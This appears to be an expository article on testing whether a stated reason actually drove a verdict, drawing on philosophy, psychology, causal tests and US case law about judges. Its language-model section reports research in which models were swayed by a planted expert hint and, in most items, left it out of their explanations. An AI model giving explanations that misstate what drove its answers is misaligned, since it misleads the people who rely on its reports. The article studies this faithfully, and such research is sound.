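# Counterfactual Tests of Whether a Stated Reason Was Operative in a Verdict

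## What it means for a stated reason to be the real one

A judge refuses bail and cites the defendant's lack of a fixed address as a sign that the defendant may flee. The verdict here is the refusal of bail, as distinct from the reasons the judge gives for it. A counterfactual test checks whether the verdict would have been different without the cited reason, for instance if the same defendant had rented a flat across town. Researchers have long used tests of this kind to study judges, and they now study language models in much the same way.

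The example is close to a real case. In 2008 a Maltese court refused bail to a Dutch national charged with drugs conspiracy. By his account, set out in the European Court of Human Rights' *Arias Mena v. Malta* (2015), the court cited the nature of the offence, the danger of tampering with evidence, and his lack of a fixed address or any ties to Malta, which made it fear that he would abscond. Maltese law requires a court that refuses bail to state its reasons. In 2012 a second Maltese court held that these reasons might have had some weight at the start but could not justify such a long detention. The second court was ruling on whether the reasons were good enough, not on whether they had actually led the first court to refuse bail.

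### Stated, justifying and operative reasons

The stated reason is the consideration the judge cites. A justifying reason supports the verdict, whether or not it moved the judge. An operative reason led the judge to the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction between justifying and operative reasons, using the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, and that may also be why the government introduced it. But the government may have acted because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing child obesity would then still be a reason for the tax, but not the government's reason for introducing it.

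In bail decisions, the stated reason can easily differ from the real one. Texas law told officials in Harris County, which includes Houston, to weigh the nature of the offence, the defendant's ability to pay and the safety of the community, among other things. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) reports that hearings took a minute or two each, and that in 2015 the hearing officers left the preset amount for the offence unchanged in roughly 82 percent of cases. That figure does not prove that officials weighed nothing, since a careful official might often arrive at the scheduled amount anyway, but a federal court did conclude that individual assessments were not taking place. If an official there mentions a missing address, the schedule is an obvious rival explanation for the amount.

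In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic statement of the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. A judge might know that a defendant has no address, believe that people without one tend to flee, want defendants to turn up for trial, and refuse bail. Even so, something else may have led the judge to refuse. As Speaks (2004) lays out Davidson's argument in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, justification cannot account for this difference, because showing that the refusal was reasonable given the judge's beliefs and aims shows only that the judge had a reason. Davidson concluded that the reason must also be a cause of the action, mainly because he saw no workable alternative.

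According to Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, most philosophers have since sided with Davidson in holding that reasons cause actions. But Capraru thinks that opponents have met Davidson's challenge and that the causal view needs a better argument. Capraru defends it by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their reasons played no part in causing their actions.

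Causation is not enough, though. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused this, but he did not do it for that reason, or intentionally at all. Similarly, a judge might read "no fixed address", remember an earlier defendant who vanished, and be so shaken that they tick the wrong box. An experiment that removes the address problem and checks whether the verdict changes would show an influence both in this case and in the ordinary one. It takes further evidence to show that the judge treated the address as a ground for refusing.

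### Why a false report need not be a lie

People can be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson describes a poisoner who wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and who may be mistaken about which motive led to the act. A judge could likewise sincerely believe that the missing address decided the matter when the seriousness of the charge did.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known evidence that such mistakes are common. Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out side by side, was the best quality, and why. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

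In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked outright about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports did not match the real effect. For some words no one reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the cue could have affected.

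People also credit influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86 percent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only after reading the passage without it predicted much the same effect.

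Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by consulting a general theory of what usually causes what. They based this on the agreement between explanations from people who had the experience and people who were only guessing. On their account, people identify the real cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. A missing address is both. A judge influenced by it would probably cite it, but a judge who wasn't might cite it too, so the reason's plausibility does little to tell the two apart.

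Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in the studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Position may have been only one of several influences on the choice of stockings, so a shopper who named something else could have been naming a more important factor. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further, calling their review of earlier research selective and arguing that their data do not support their conclusions after allowing for participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that although the work was often cited, no experimental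 programme was then continuing it. The experiments with stockings and detergents still show that sincere people can misreport what influenced them, but they do not show how often judges, who have training and a file in front of them, do so.

Some lawyers had suspected something similar much earlier. Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* that he decided hard cases by waiting for a hunch, and he called the written explanation the "apologia" for the decision. Jerome Frank and the other American legal realists also doubted that legal rules and precedents did much to determine outcomes. On that view, the opinion comes after the hunch and justifies it in legal terms. Even if they were right about the order of events, a hunch can itself be a response to the missing address, so a reason that a judge writes down afterwards may still be the operative one.

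### Comparing a verdict with the one that did not happen

To claim that the missing address made the difference is to compare what happened with something that did not. Statisticians speak of potential outcomes, meaning the verdicts that a case would receive under each of the conditions in question, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Write 1 for a refusal of bail and 0 for release. Let *Y*(no address) be the verdict this defendant gets without an address, and *Y*(address) the verdict the same defendant would get with one. The effect of the missing address on this case is then

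*Y*(no address) − *Y*(address).

If the judge refuses bail in the first condition and grants it in the second, the effect is 1 and the missing address made the difference. If the judge refuses in both, the effect is 0, which may mean the address was irrelevant or that another reason was enough on its own.

Nobody can observe both verdicts, because the defendant either had an address on the day or did not. Comparing different defendants instead can be badly misleading. Suppose a court refuses bail to 60 of 100 defendants without an address and to 30 of 100 with one. The 30-point gap may come from the address, but it may also arise because defendants without an address have, for example, missed more court dates.

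Random assignment deals with this. If a coin toss decided which case files showed an address, the two groups of files would be alike on average in everything else, and the gap between their refusal rates would estimate the average effect of the address. Researchers can do that with invented files. They cannot randomly assign addresses in real courts, but many courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Judges Exhibit Gender Bias?*, used the effectively random assignment of Chinese divorce cases. They measured the gap between the rates at which judges granted women's and men's petitions, and found it was 1.2 percentage points more favourable to women among female judges than among male judges. Because of the random assignment, a difference in caseloads is an unlikely explanation. However, the judges' gender was not randomly assigned, so other differences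 between female and male judges may have contributed to the result. The assignment also varied only who decided each case, not the grounds that a judge could cite.

In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign the cases to groups, as a coin toss would. Suppose a computer fault wipes the address line from some bail files and leaves it in others, with no connection to who the defendants are. A researcher could then compare the two sets almost as if the addresses had been removed at random. But if the fault affected only the files from one busy police station, the two sets might also differ in other ways that influence bail decisions, which is the problem the natural experiment was meant to avoid.

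### Answers and explanations from a language model

A language model is a program that produces text. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which piece of text comes next, and then train it further to answer requests usefully. When it receives a question, it converts the text into numbers, transforms these through many layers of calculation, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If a model is given the bail file and asked for a verdict and then a reason, it uses this same process to produce both "refuse bail" and "because the defendant has no fixed address".

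A model's explanation is text generated like the rest of its output, not a record of the computation behind its answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that when a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a separate computation that starts from text including the answer, and that nothing guarantees this computation draws on whatever drove the first one. It could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can affect the answer because the model computes the answer from all the text so far. But that text also includes the rest of the file, and something in the file can influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

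Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows how large the gap between a stated reason and the real one can be. He gave four small, openly available models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each once unchanged and once with an added sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three of the four models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option from about 22 percent by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of items for three of the four models, and in 6.4 percent for the other. These rates come from small models and one kind of hint, so they may not hold for the strongest systems.

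A judge who has ruled on a file cannot rule on it again as if for the first time, but a researcher can give a model the same question with and without a hint and compare the answers. This comparison is still an imperfect view of both potential outcomes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers to identical input on different runs, so one changed answer may be due to chance.

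Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what actually influenced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but miss the computations that mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* considers it unlikely that models' accounts of themselves reflect genuine introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic, based on a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should improve these predictions, and the paper reports that models' explanations do. This is compatible with Eftekharizadeh's result, because an explanation may reveal a good deal about how a model handles bail cases in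 general and still omit the one sentence that decided this case.

### Whether the reason mattered, and whether writing it down did

A test of a stated reason checks whether the consideration a judge cites influenced the verdict. There is also a literature on whether having to write reasons at all changes what judges decide. That is a separate question, but it is easy to mistake findings about it for answers to the first.

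Smith wants courts to justify in writing every bail ruling that imposes more than a promise to return, partly because writing would push judges to engage with the law and the defendant. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that Chinese judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less swayed by prejudicial material than judges who decided straight away. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four experiments on the related question of whether giving reasons affects judges' readiness to depart from a formal rule when it conflicts with fairness in the case.

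None of this shows whether a particular written reason was operative. Liu also found that simply making judges take time to deliberate reduced bias to a similar degree. The benefit of writing reasons may therefore come from the extra thought, and a judge could reach a fairer verdict on bail while citing an address problem that played no part in it.

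## Would the verdict have changed without the reason?

To find out whether a missing address led a judge to refuse bail, we can first ask whether the judge would have released the same defendant if he had had an address. Lawyers call this the but-for test, since the question is whether the verdict would have been different but for the missing address.

Using the test to identify operative reasons takes two premises:

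1. If a reason was operative, the verdict would have been different without it.
2. If the verdict would have been different without some consideration, the judge acted on that consideration as a reason.

An unchanged verdict shows that a reason was not operative only if premise 1 is true, and a changed verdict shows that it was operative only if premise 2 is true. Both premises hold in simple cases, but both have exceptions, some common in court.

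### When an operative reason makes no difference

Suppose the judge also reads in the file that the defendant threatened a witness, and would refuse bail for either the threat or the missing address alone. The judge weighs both and refuses. If either ground had been absent, the other would still have been enough, so neither passes the but-for test. By premise 1, then, neither ground was operative, which means the judge refused bail on no ground.

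This is overdetermination, which lawyers know best from cases about fires. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) describe two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test neither fire was a cause, which they consider contrary to common sense, the laws of nature and court decisions. They add that overdetermination is not rare. It is probably frequent in bail rulings, since judges often list several grounds. The Maltese court cited at least three, and if each would have been enough on its own, the but-for test would count none as operative.

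A backup reason causes a different problem. Suppose the judge sees on page one that the defendant has no address, refuses bail, and never reads page four, which describes the threat. If the file had shown an address, the judge would have read on, found the threat and refused anyway. The missing address again fails the but-for test, although it is the only ground the judge acted on. In Wright and Puppe's version, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. Similarly, when researchers disable one component of a neural network, another may take over.

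The test can give the wrong answer even when no single ground is enough for the verdict. Suppose a judge refuses bail whenever a file contains at least two of three warning signs, and one file contains all three. Removing any one sign leaves two, so the judge would still refuse bail and no sign passes the test. A New York court faced a similar problem in 1904, when 26 mill owners had each put a small amount of sewage into a creek. No owner's share would have done harm alone, and removing one share would hardly have helped, but together they made the land downstream useless. The court held that all the owners had caused the damage.

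Some lawyers try to save the but-for test by describing the outcome more narrowly. A refusal of bail *on the ground of no fixed address* would not have happened if the defendant had had a fixed address. But this shows only that the judge would have written a different ruling. Describing the outcome this way assumes that the stated reason was operative, which is the point in dispute. Wright and Puppe object that the same method can turn anything into a cause. For example, if the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury.

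Another repair is to remove the competing grounds together. Under what German lawyers call the formula of alternatives, two conditions are each a cause if removing either one alone leaves the result in place but removing both does not. This gives the expected answer for the judge who weighed both grounds, but it wrongly counts the unread threat as a cause for the judge who never reached page four. It can also count irrelevant facts as causes. If a researcher removes the missing address, the threat and the defendant's green jacket all at once, the verdict changes, and the jacket seems to have contributed to it.

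Wright and Puppe report that the German scholar Friedrich Toepel is almost alone in accepting the but-for test's implication that, where two conditions were each enough, neither was individually a cause. The philosopher David Lewis set such cases aside as useless for testing theories because he thought people have no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone does have firm opinions and counts both conditions as causes. Toepel's position is consistent, but in the bail case it means that a judge who sincerely weighed two good grounds acted on neither.

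### Tests for verdicts with more than one ground

The best-known alternative in law is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set." Under this test, a condition contributed to a result if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the result, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal philosophers at Oxford, proposed the underlying idea in 1959, and Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) developed it into a general test. Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001) reported that most scholars considered Wright's version an improvement on the original.

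For the judge who weighed both grounds, one set consists of the missing address, the judge's view that a missing address justifies refusal, and background facts such as the judge's power to refuse. That set is enough for a refusal without the threat, but not if the missing address is removed, so the missing address was a cause. The same test, applied to a set that contains the threat instead, shows that the threat was a cause too. For the judge who looks for two warning signs out of three, each sign is needed in a set that contains it and one other.

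For the judge who stopped at page one, the test works only if every condition in the set must have been "actually present". A threat on page four leads to a refusal only if the judge reads page four. This judge did not, so the set containing the threat was incomplete and the threat was not a cause. Wright and Puppe treat the late fire the same way, since there was no house left for it to burn. But a researcher who left out the reading step would find the set complete and count the unread threat as a cause.

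The NESS test therefore needs a good account of how the verdict came about. Physics provides such an account for fires, but nobody has comparable laws for judges' decisions. Hart and Honoré themselves thought their idea did not apply to people's reasons for acting, but Wright dropped that restriction.

Two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, developed a different test, which starts from a model: a list of factors with equations for how each depends on the others. In the version Halpern published in 2015, a factor caused a result if three conditions are met. First, the factor and the result both occurred. Second, changing the factor would have changed the result, with certain other factors (possibly none) held at their actual values. Third, if the proposed cause combines several factors, no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

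For the judge who stopped at page one, let *A* be 1 if the file shows no address, *T* be 1 if it contains the threat, *S* be 1 if the judge reaches the threat and acts on it, and *R* be 1 if the judge refuses bail. The equations are

*S* = *T* and not *A*

*R* = *A* or *S*.

In the actual case, *A*, *T* and *R* were 1 and *S* was 0. Changing *A* to 0 changes *S* to 1, and the judge still refuses, so the but-for test fails. But if *S* is held at its actual value of 0, changing *A* to 0 also changes *R* to 0. That is, if the file had shown an address and the judge had still not turned to page four, the defendant would have gone home. The missing address was therefore a cause. The threat was not, because changing it makes no difference while the other factors keep their actual values.

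For the judge who weighed both grounds, the only equation is *R* = *A* or *T*. Changing *A* alone does not change the verdict, even with *T* held at its actual value of 1. Only changing both produces a release, so the cause is the pair of grounds, and each ground is only part of it. The rule against unnecessary parts excludes the green jacket. Earlier versions of the test also allowed some imagined changes to the other factors, and so count each ground as a cause by itself.

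| What the judge did | Ground | But-for test | NESS test | Halpern-Pearl test (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed both grounds | Missing address | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Weighed both grounds | Threat to witness | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Stopped at the address | Missing address | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Stopped at the address | Threat to witness | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

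NESS and Halpern-Pearl differ fairly little, since each test gives both grounds some role when the judge weighed both. The but-for test differs from them much more, because it misses every ground that contributed to the verdict.

When either of two grounds is enough for a verdict, verdicts alone cannot show which ground the judge relied on. Suppose a researcher could show the same judge four versions of a bail file. The judge would refuse bail when the file showed a missing address, a threat, or both, and grant it when the file showed neither. These four verdicts would be the same whether the judge weighed both grounds, stopped at the address, or read the file from the back and stopped at the threat. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher needs evidence about the process, such as which pages the judge opened or what the judge noted down before deciding.

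### When a consideration makes a difference without being a reason

Premise 2 fails most obviously for enabling conditions. The judge could not have refused bail if the police had not made an arrest or if the clerk had lost the file. The verdict depended on the arrest and on the file being available, but neither was a ground for it.

The problem is harder to spot when the enabling condition is also the stated reason. Suppose a court office sends every defendant without an address to a separate list, and the judge who hears that list is unusually strict and pays no attention to addresses. With an address, the defendant would have come before a more lenient judge and been released. The missing address changed the outcome, and the strict judge may even cite it out of habit, but it was not one of that judge's operative reasons. A researcher could detect this by adding an address to the file while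 keeping the same judge, who would still refuse release.

That precaution does not help with deviant causal chains, such as those of Davidson's climber and the shaken judge who ticks the wrong box, because editing the file would change that judge's verdict too. Philosophers usually say that a reason must cause an action in the right way, but Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. There may be indirect signs of whether the judge acted on the reason. A judge who fears the defendant will flee because he has no address should be reassured by a place in a supervised hostel, while a judge who was merely shaken might not notice it.

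### What it takes for a belief to rest on a reason

Philosophers who study knowledge have a parallel dispute about beliefs. A judge who refuses bail usually believes that the defendant would abscond, and may have several reasons for believing it but base the belief on only some of them. The connection between a belief and the reasons it is based on is called the basing relation. The natural view is that a belief is based on the reasons that caused it or sustain it.

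The American philosopher Keith Lehrer attacked this view in the 1970s with a story about a lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The evidence that the client committed seven of them is overwhelming, and everyone assumes that he also committed the eighth. The lawyer trusts tarot cards completely, and the cards say that the client is innocent of the eighth. He therefore goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument that the client did not do it. He sees that the argument is sound, but the crimes are so horrifying that it would not persuade him by itself, and only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer concluded that the lawyer knows, on the basis of the argument, that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, even though the argument neither produced his belief nor sustains it.

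Causal theorists deny that the lawyer knows this. Alvin Goldman, who defended a causal account of justified belief, replied that the more clearly he imagined the cards alone determining the lawyer's belief, the more wrong it seemed to credit the lawyer with knowledge. On this view, the lawyer could offer the argument to a court, but his belief does not rest on it.

Marshall Swain tried to keep a causal account and still agree with Lehrer about the lawyer. He proposed that a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it, as long as the reason would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing and the person had still held the belief. If the cards had played no part and the lawyer had still believed in his client's innocence, the argument would presumably have caused the belief, so on Swain's account the belief rests on the argument.

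The problem is that Swain's condition also counts backup reasons. A judge who has read the whole file might refuse bail because of the missing address and give the threat no thought, but would have relied on the threat if the address had been in order. Under Swain's condition, the verdict rests on the threat as well. That may be acceptable if the question is whether the judge is entitled to the conclusion, since the judge has a second good ground for it, but it is the wrong answer to the question of what led the judge there. In Lehrer's story, too, the cards are the operative reason and the argument is a justifying one.

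### Removing the fact, the belief or the weight

"Without the missing address" can mean several things, and each corresponds to a different test.

If the stated reason for a verdict is that the defendant had no flat, a test can suppose that the defendant actually had one. This shows whether the defendant's circumstances mattered, but it may not isolate the effect of the flat, because other facts would usually differ too. A person who can rent a flat may also have a job and a clean record of turning up at court, and the police might have written a different report.

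A test can instead remove the judge's belief, by supposing that the defendant was homeless but the judge did not think so. Removing the belief and removing the fact can give different results when the case file is wrong. If a police officer mistakenly recorded "no fixed address" for a defendant who had a flat, there was no homelessness to remove, yet the judge's belief in it may have decided the case. Researchers who alter case files are changing what the judge believes. They also have to choose what to write in place of "no fixed address", because a judge may assume the worst from a blank line but not from a street name.

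Finally, a test can leave the fact and the judge's belief in it unchanged but remove the weight the judge gives it. The judge knows that the defendant has no address but treats this as irrelevant, perhaps because a higher court has forbidden judges to count it. This version comes closest to testing whether the reason was operative, but it is the hardest to carry out, because a researcher can delete a line from a file, but a judge told to ignore the line may not ignore it.

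### How American law chooses among the tests

American courts have had to settle these questions in job disputes, where the employer usually has both lawful and unlawful reasons. The leading rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to renew the contract of a teacher, Doyle. When he asked why, the superintendent replied in a letter that he lacked tact and cited two incidents. Doyle had told a radio station about a memorandum on teachers' dress, and he had made obscene gestures at students in the cafeteria. The trial court held that the call to the radio station was protected speech. Relying on the letter, it found that the call had played a substantial part in the decision and ordered the board to reinstate Doyle.

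In this case, the employer's stated reason was the evidence of the operative reason. The inference is stronger than usual because an employer has little cause to invent a reason that turns out to be unlawful.

The Supreme Court agreed that Doyle had met his burden by showing that protected speech was a "motivating factor". But it held that the board should then have been allowed to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have reached the same decision without the speech. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. The justices argued that an employee should not end up better off for having spoken. Otherwise, a teacher whom the board was going to drop anyway could secure his job by calling a radio station.

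In one part of the opinion the justices imagine that the call never came to the board's attention, and in another that it never happened. The difference might matter, because the superintendent complained in a letter that the broadcast had caused concern in neighbouring communities. Without the call there would have been no such concern, but a board that knew of the call and gave it no weight might still have worried about the neighbours. The effect of a successful defence is also unclear. Nahmod, in *Mt. Healthy and Causation-in-fact*, points out that parts of the opinion suggest that the employer has then not violated the Constitution, while others suggest only that the employee cannot recover for losing the job.

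Overdetermination came up in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). The accounting firm Price Waterhouse had put on hold the partnership bid of Ann Hopkins, the only woman among 88 candidates. Partners complained that she was harsh with staff, and the trial judge found that this concern was genuine but that sex stereotypes had also played a part. One partner had recommended a course at charm school, and the man who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely.

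The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae* urged a test much like NESS, under which an illegal motive caused a decision if it was sufficient by itself or necessary in combination with other motives. The employee would have to prove this. Four of the nine justices, in an opinion by William Brennan, also rejected the idea that "because of" sex means but-for causation. They imagined two forces moving an object, either of which would have moved it alone, and thought it absurd to say that neither was a cause. To win, however, Hopkins needed only to show that sex had played a motivating part. The firm could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision if it had not taken her sex into account.

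Under Brennan's opinion, sex played a motivating part in a decision if a truthful employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of decision, would have said that one of them was that the candidate was a woman. This test is weak because people can answer honestly and still leave out what influenced them, as the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings may have done.

The four justices were stricter about backup reasons than a plain but-for test would be. An employer could not rely on a lawful and sufficient reason that had not motivated it at the time. The firm also had to show that its complaint about Hopkins's manner, standing alone, would actually have led it to put her on hold, not just that it would have justified doing so.

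The justices also disagreed about how an employer could prove this. Brennan's group expected some objective evidence in most cases. Byron White, who supplied a fifth vote, thought the employer's credible testimony should be enough where the lawful motive gave ample grounds for the decision. Such testimony is a self-report about a hypothetical case, and Nisbett and Wilson's results give little reason to trust it. Sandra Day O'Connor, the sixth vote, read the statute as requiring but-for causation. She agreed to place the burden on the employer only where direct evidence showed that the employer had relied substantially on an unlawful criterion.

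The burden of proof matters because there is often little evidence about hypothetical decisions. If the employer cannot prove that it would have decided the same way, the court treats sex as having made the difference. A ruling against the employer may therefore reflect a lack of evidence rather than a finding that the verdict would have changed. Brennan quoted an earlier labour case in which the Court called this fair because the employer had created the uncertainty by acting on an illegal motive.

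The Supreme Court distinguished this from pretext cases, where the employee claims the employer's stated reason is false. In those cases the employee carries the burden of persuasion throughout, and the court asks whether the stated reason was the true one. (Courts ask a similar question when lawyers strike people from juries.) Brennan and the justices who joined him thought this question makes no sense once both lawful and unlawful reasons have contributed, because it assumes the decision had a single source.

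Congress changed the rules in 1991. Under the amendment, now in the U.S. Code (2011), an employee proves a violation by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". The employer can still try to prove that it would have decided the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* explains that this is now only a limited defence, which spares the employer from paying damages or reinstating the employee but does not undo the violation. In effect, an operative reason is enough to establish a violation, but the main remedies also depend on whether that reason changed the outcome.

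The amendment did not cover every kind of claim. In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee who alleges retaliation for complaining about discrimination must prove but-for causation. The dissenters objected that employees often bring discrimination and retaliation claims together, so one lawsuit may now involve two tests. Another standard applies to age discrimination by federal employers. The OCWR (2020), the office that handles workplace rights in Congress, summarises it as forbidding personnel actions "tainted by" considerations of age. According to the legal scholar Verstein, appeals courts disagree with one another throughout the law of mixed motives.

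The but-for test returned to prominence with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An event can have many but-for causes. If a crash happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each failure was a but-for cause. So an employer cannot avoid liability by pointing to another factor, as long as the employee's sex was also necessary for the decision. An employee who relies on but-for causation has to prove that the decision depended on sex, while the easier motivating-factor test from 1991 remains available. The National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock* notes that under a separate law against race discrimination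 in contracts, the plaintiff has the burden of proving but-for causation for the whole lawsuit.

Counting several but-for causes does not solve overdetermination. Each failure was necessary for the car crash, but neither ground was necessary in the bail case. The test in *Bostock* also removes the fact, since it compares the employee with someone of the other sex. Krishnamurthi (2022) argues in *Not the Standard You're Looking For* that sex cannot be changed without changing something else. Gerald Bostock was a man attracted to men. If we change his sex but keep his attraction to men, he becomes a straight woman, whom the employer would presumably not have fired. If we instead keep the fact that he is gay, he becomes a woman attracted to women, whom the employer might well have fired.

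Krishnamurthi and the philosopher of law Mitchell Berman propose a rule for choosing between such comparisons. When one change forces another, the analyst should not alter facts known to have been among the decider's motivating reasons. The employer objected to Bostock's being gay, so the comparison should keep that fixed, and the but-for test then shows no dependence on sex. Krishnamurthi supports the outcome in *Bostock* and counts this mismatch against textualism, the method of reading a statute by the ordinary meaning of its words, which Gorsuch claimed to follow. The legal scholar Katie Eyer replies that sexual orientation is only a combination of a person's sex and the sex of those they are attracted to, so it should not be held fixed as a separate fact. Krishnamurthi also argues that the but-for test itself covers too much, since it could threaten affirmative action, and too little,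 since it may not protect bisexual employees. An employer who fires a man for being bisexual would also fire a bisexual woman, so changing the employee's sex would not change the verdict.

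## What random case assignment and changes in the law reveal about judges

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of a real case, so researchers who study courts look for variation that arises without their intervention. The most useful source is the random assignment of cases to judges, which many courts use. Other sources include higher-court rulings that change the weight judges should give to a ground, and legally irrelevant events, such as meal breaks, that fall between cases.

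### What a lottery of judges measures

*Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) describes how the main criminal courthouse in Chicago assigns cases. Each morning, clerks take the new files, remove those with murder or sex-crime charges, and type the other case numbers into a computer that picks a judge at random. One of the three researchers spent several days observing this procedure.

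Suppose a computer randomly assigns bail cases to Judge A or Judge B, so that their caseloads are alike on average, even in things no researcher recorded. If Judge A refuses bail in 50 percent of cases and Judge B in 30 percent, and there are enough cases to rule out chance, the difference must come from the judges. Moving a random case from Judge B to Judge A would raise the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points.

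Random assignment changes which judge hears a case, but not whether the defendant has an address. Missing addresses may worry Judge A more than Judge B, but a general reluctance to release anyone would produce the same 20-point gap in refusals. Both judges might cite the missing address every time they refuse. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of changing the judge, not the effect of any reason the judge gives.

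### How often two judges would disagree

The difference between two judges' rates can mislead even as a measure of how much the judge matters. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) imagines two judges who would each favour the plaintiff in half of the same set of cases. They might favour the same half and always agree, favour opposite halves and never agree, or both be tossing coins. Their rates are equal in all three scenarios, so equal rates do not show whether the judges agree, let alone whether they act on the same grounds.

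The two rates do put limits on the disagreement. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of cases in which each judge would favour the plaintiff, and let *b* be the share in which both would. The first judge alone favours the plaintiff in *p*₁ − *b* of the cases and the second judge alone in *p*₂ − *b*, so they disagree in

*D* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*b*.

Nobody can observe *b* when each case goes to only one judge, but it cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates. Putting the smaller rate in place of *b* gives the least possible disagreement, |*p*₁ − *p*₂|. There is also a smallest possible *b*. If the two rates add up to 1 or less, the judges may have no case in common in which both favour the plaintiff, and disagreement can be as high as *p*₁ + *p*₂. If the rates add up to more than 1, the two sets of cases must overlap by at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, and disagreement can be no higher than 2 − *p*₁ −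 *p*₂. Together,

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≤ *D* ≤ min(*p*₁ + *p*₂, 2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂).

Fischman's example compares U.S. Supreme Court justices Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Ginsburg 62 percent. Based on these figures alone, they could have disagreed in as few as 62 − 29 = 33 percent of cases or as many as 29 + 62 = 91 percent. Because both justices sat on the same cases, we can observe the actual rate, which was 41 percent. Ginsburg alone voted in the liberal direction in 37 percent of cases, and Thomas alone did so in 4 percent.

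Disagreement is lowest when one judge is at least as favourable to plaintiffs as the other in every case. That seems roughly true of Thomas and Ginsburg, but we can't check it for trial judges who never hear the same case. Fischman suggests narrowing the range by calculating it separately for groups of similar cases, or by asking judges how they would decide a sample of each other's cases. He considers sentencing councils, where several judges recommend a sentence for the same real offender, more credible than questionnaires, because judges filling in a questionnaire hear no advocates and their answers don't send anyone to prison.

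### Errors and cases that the law leaves open

Two judges can disagree without either making an error, since the law may permit either verdict. Fischman calls a case indeterminate if the law does not require a unique result, and calls a decision an error if it conflicts with a result the law does require. Measuring the rate of indeterminacy or error requires first settling what the law is, but judges' decision rates show which combinations of the two rates are possible.

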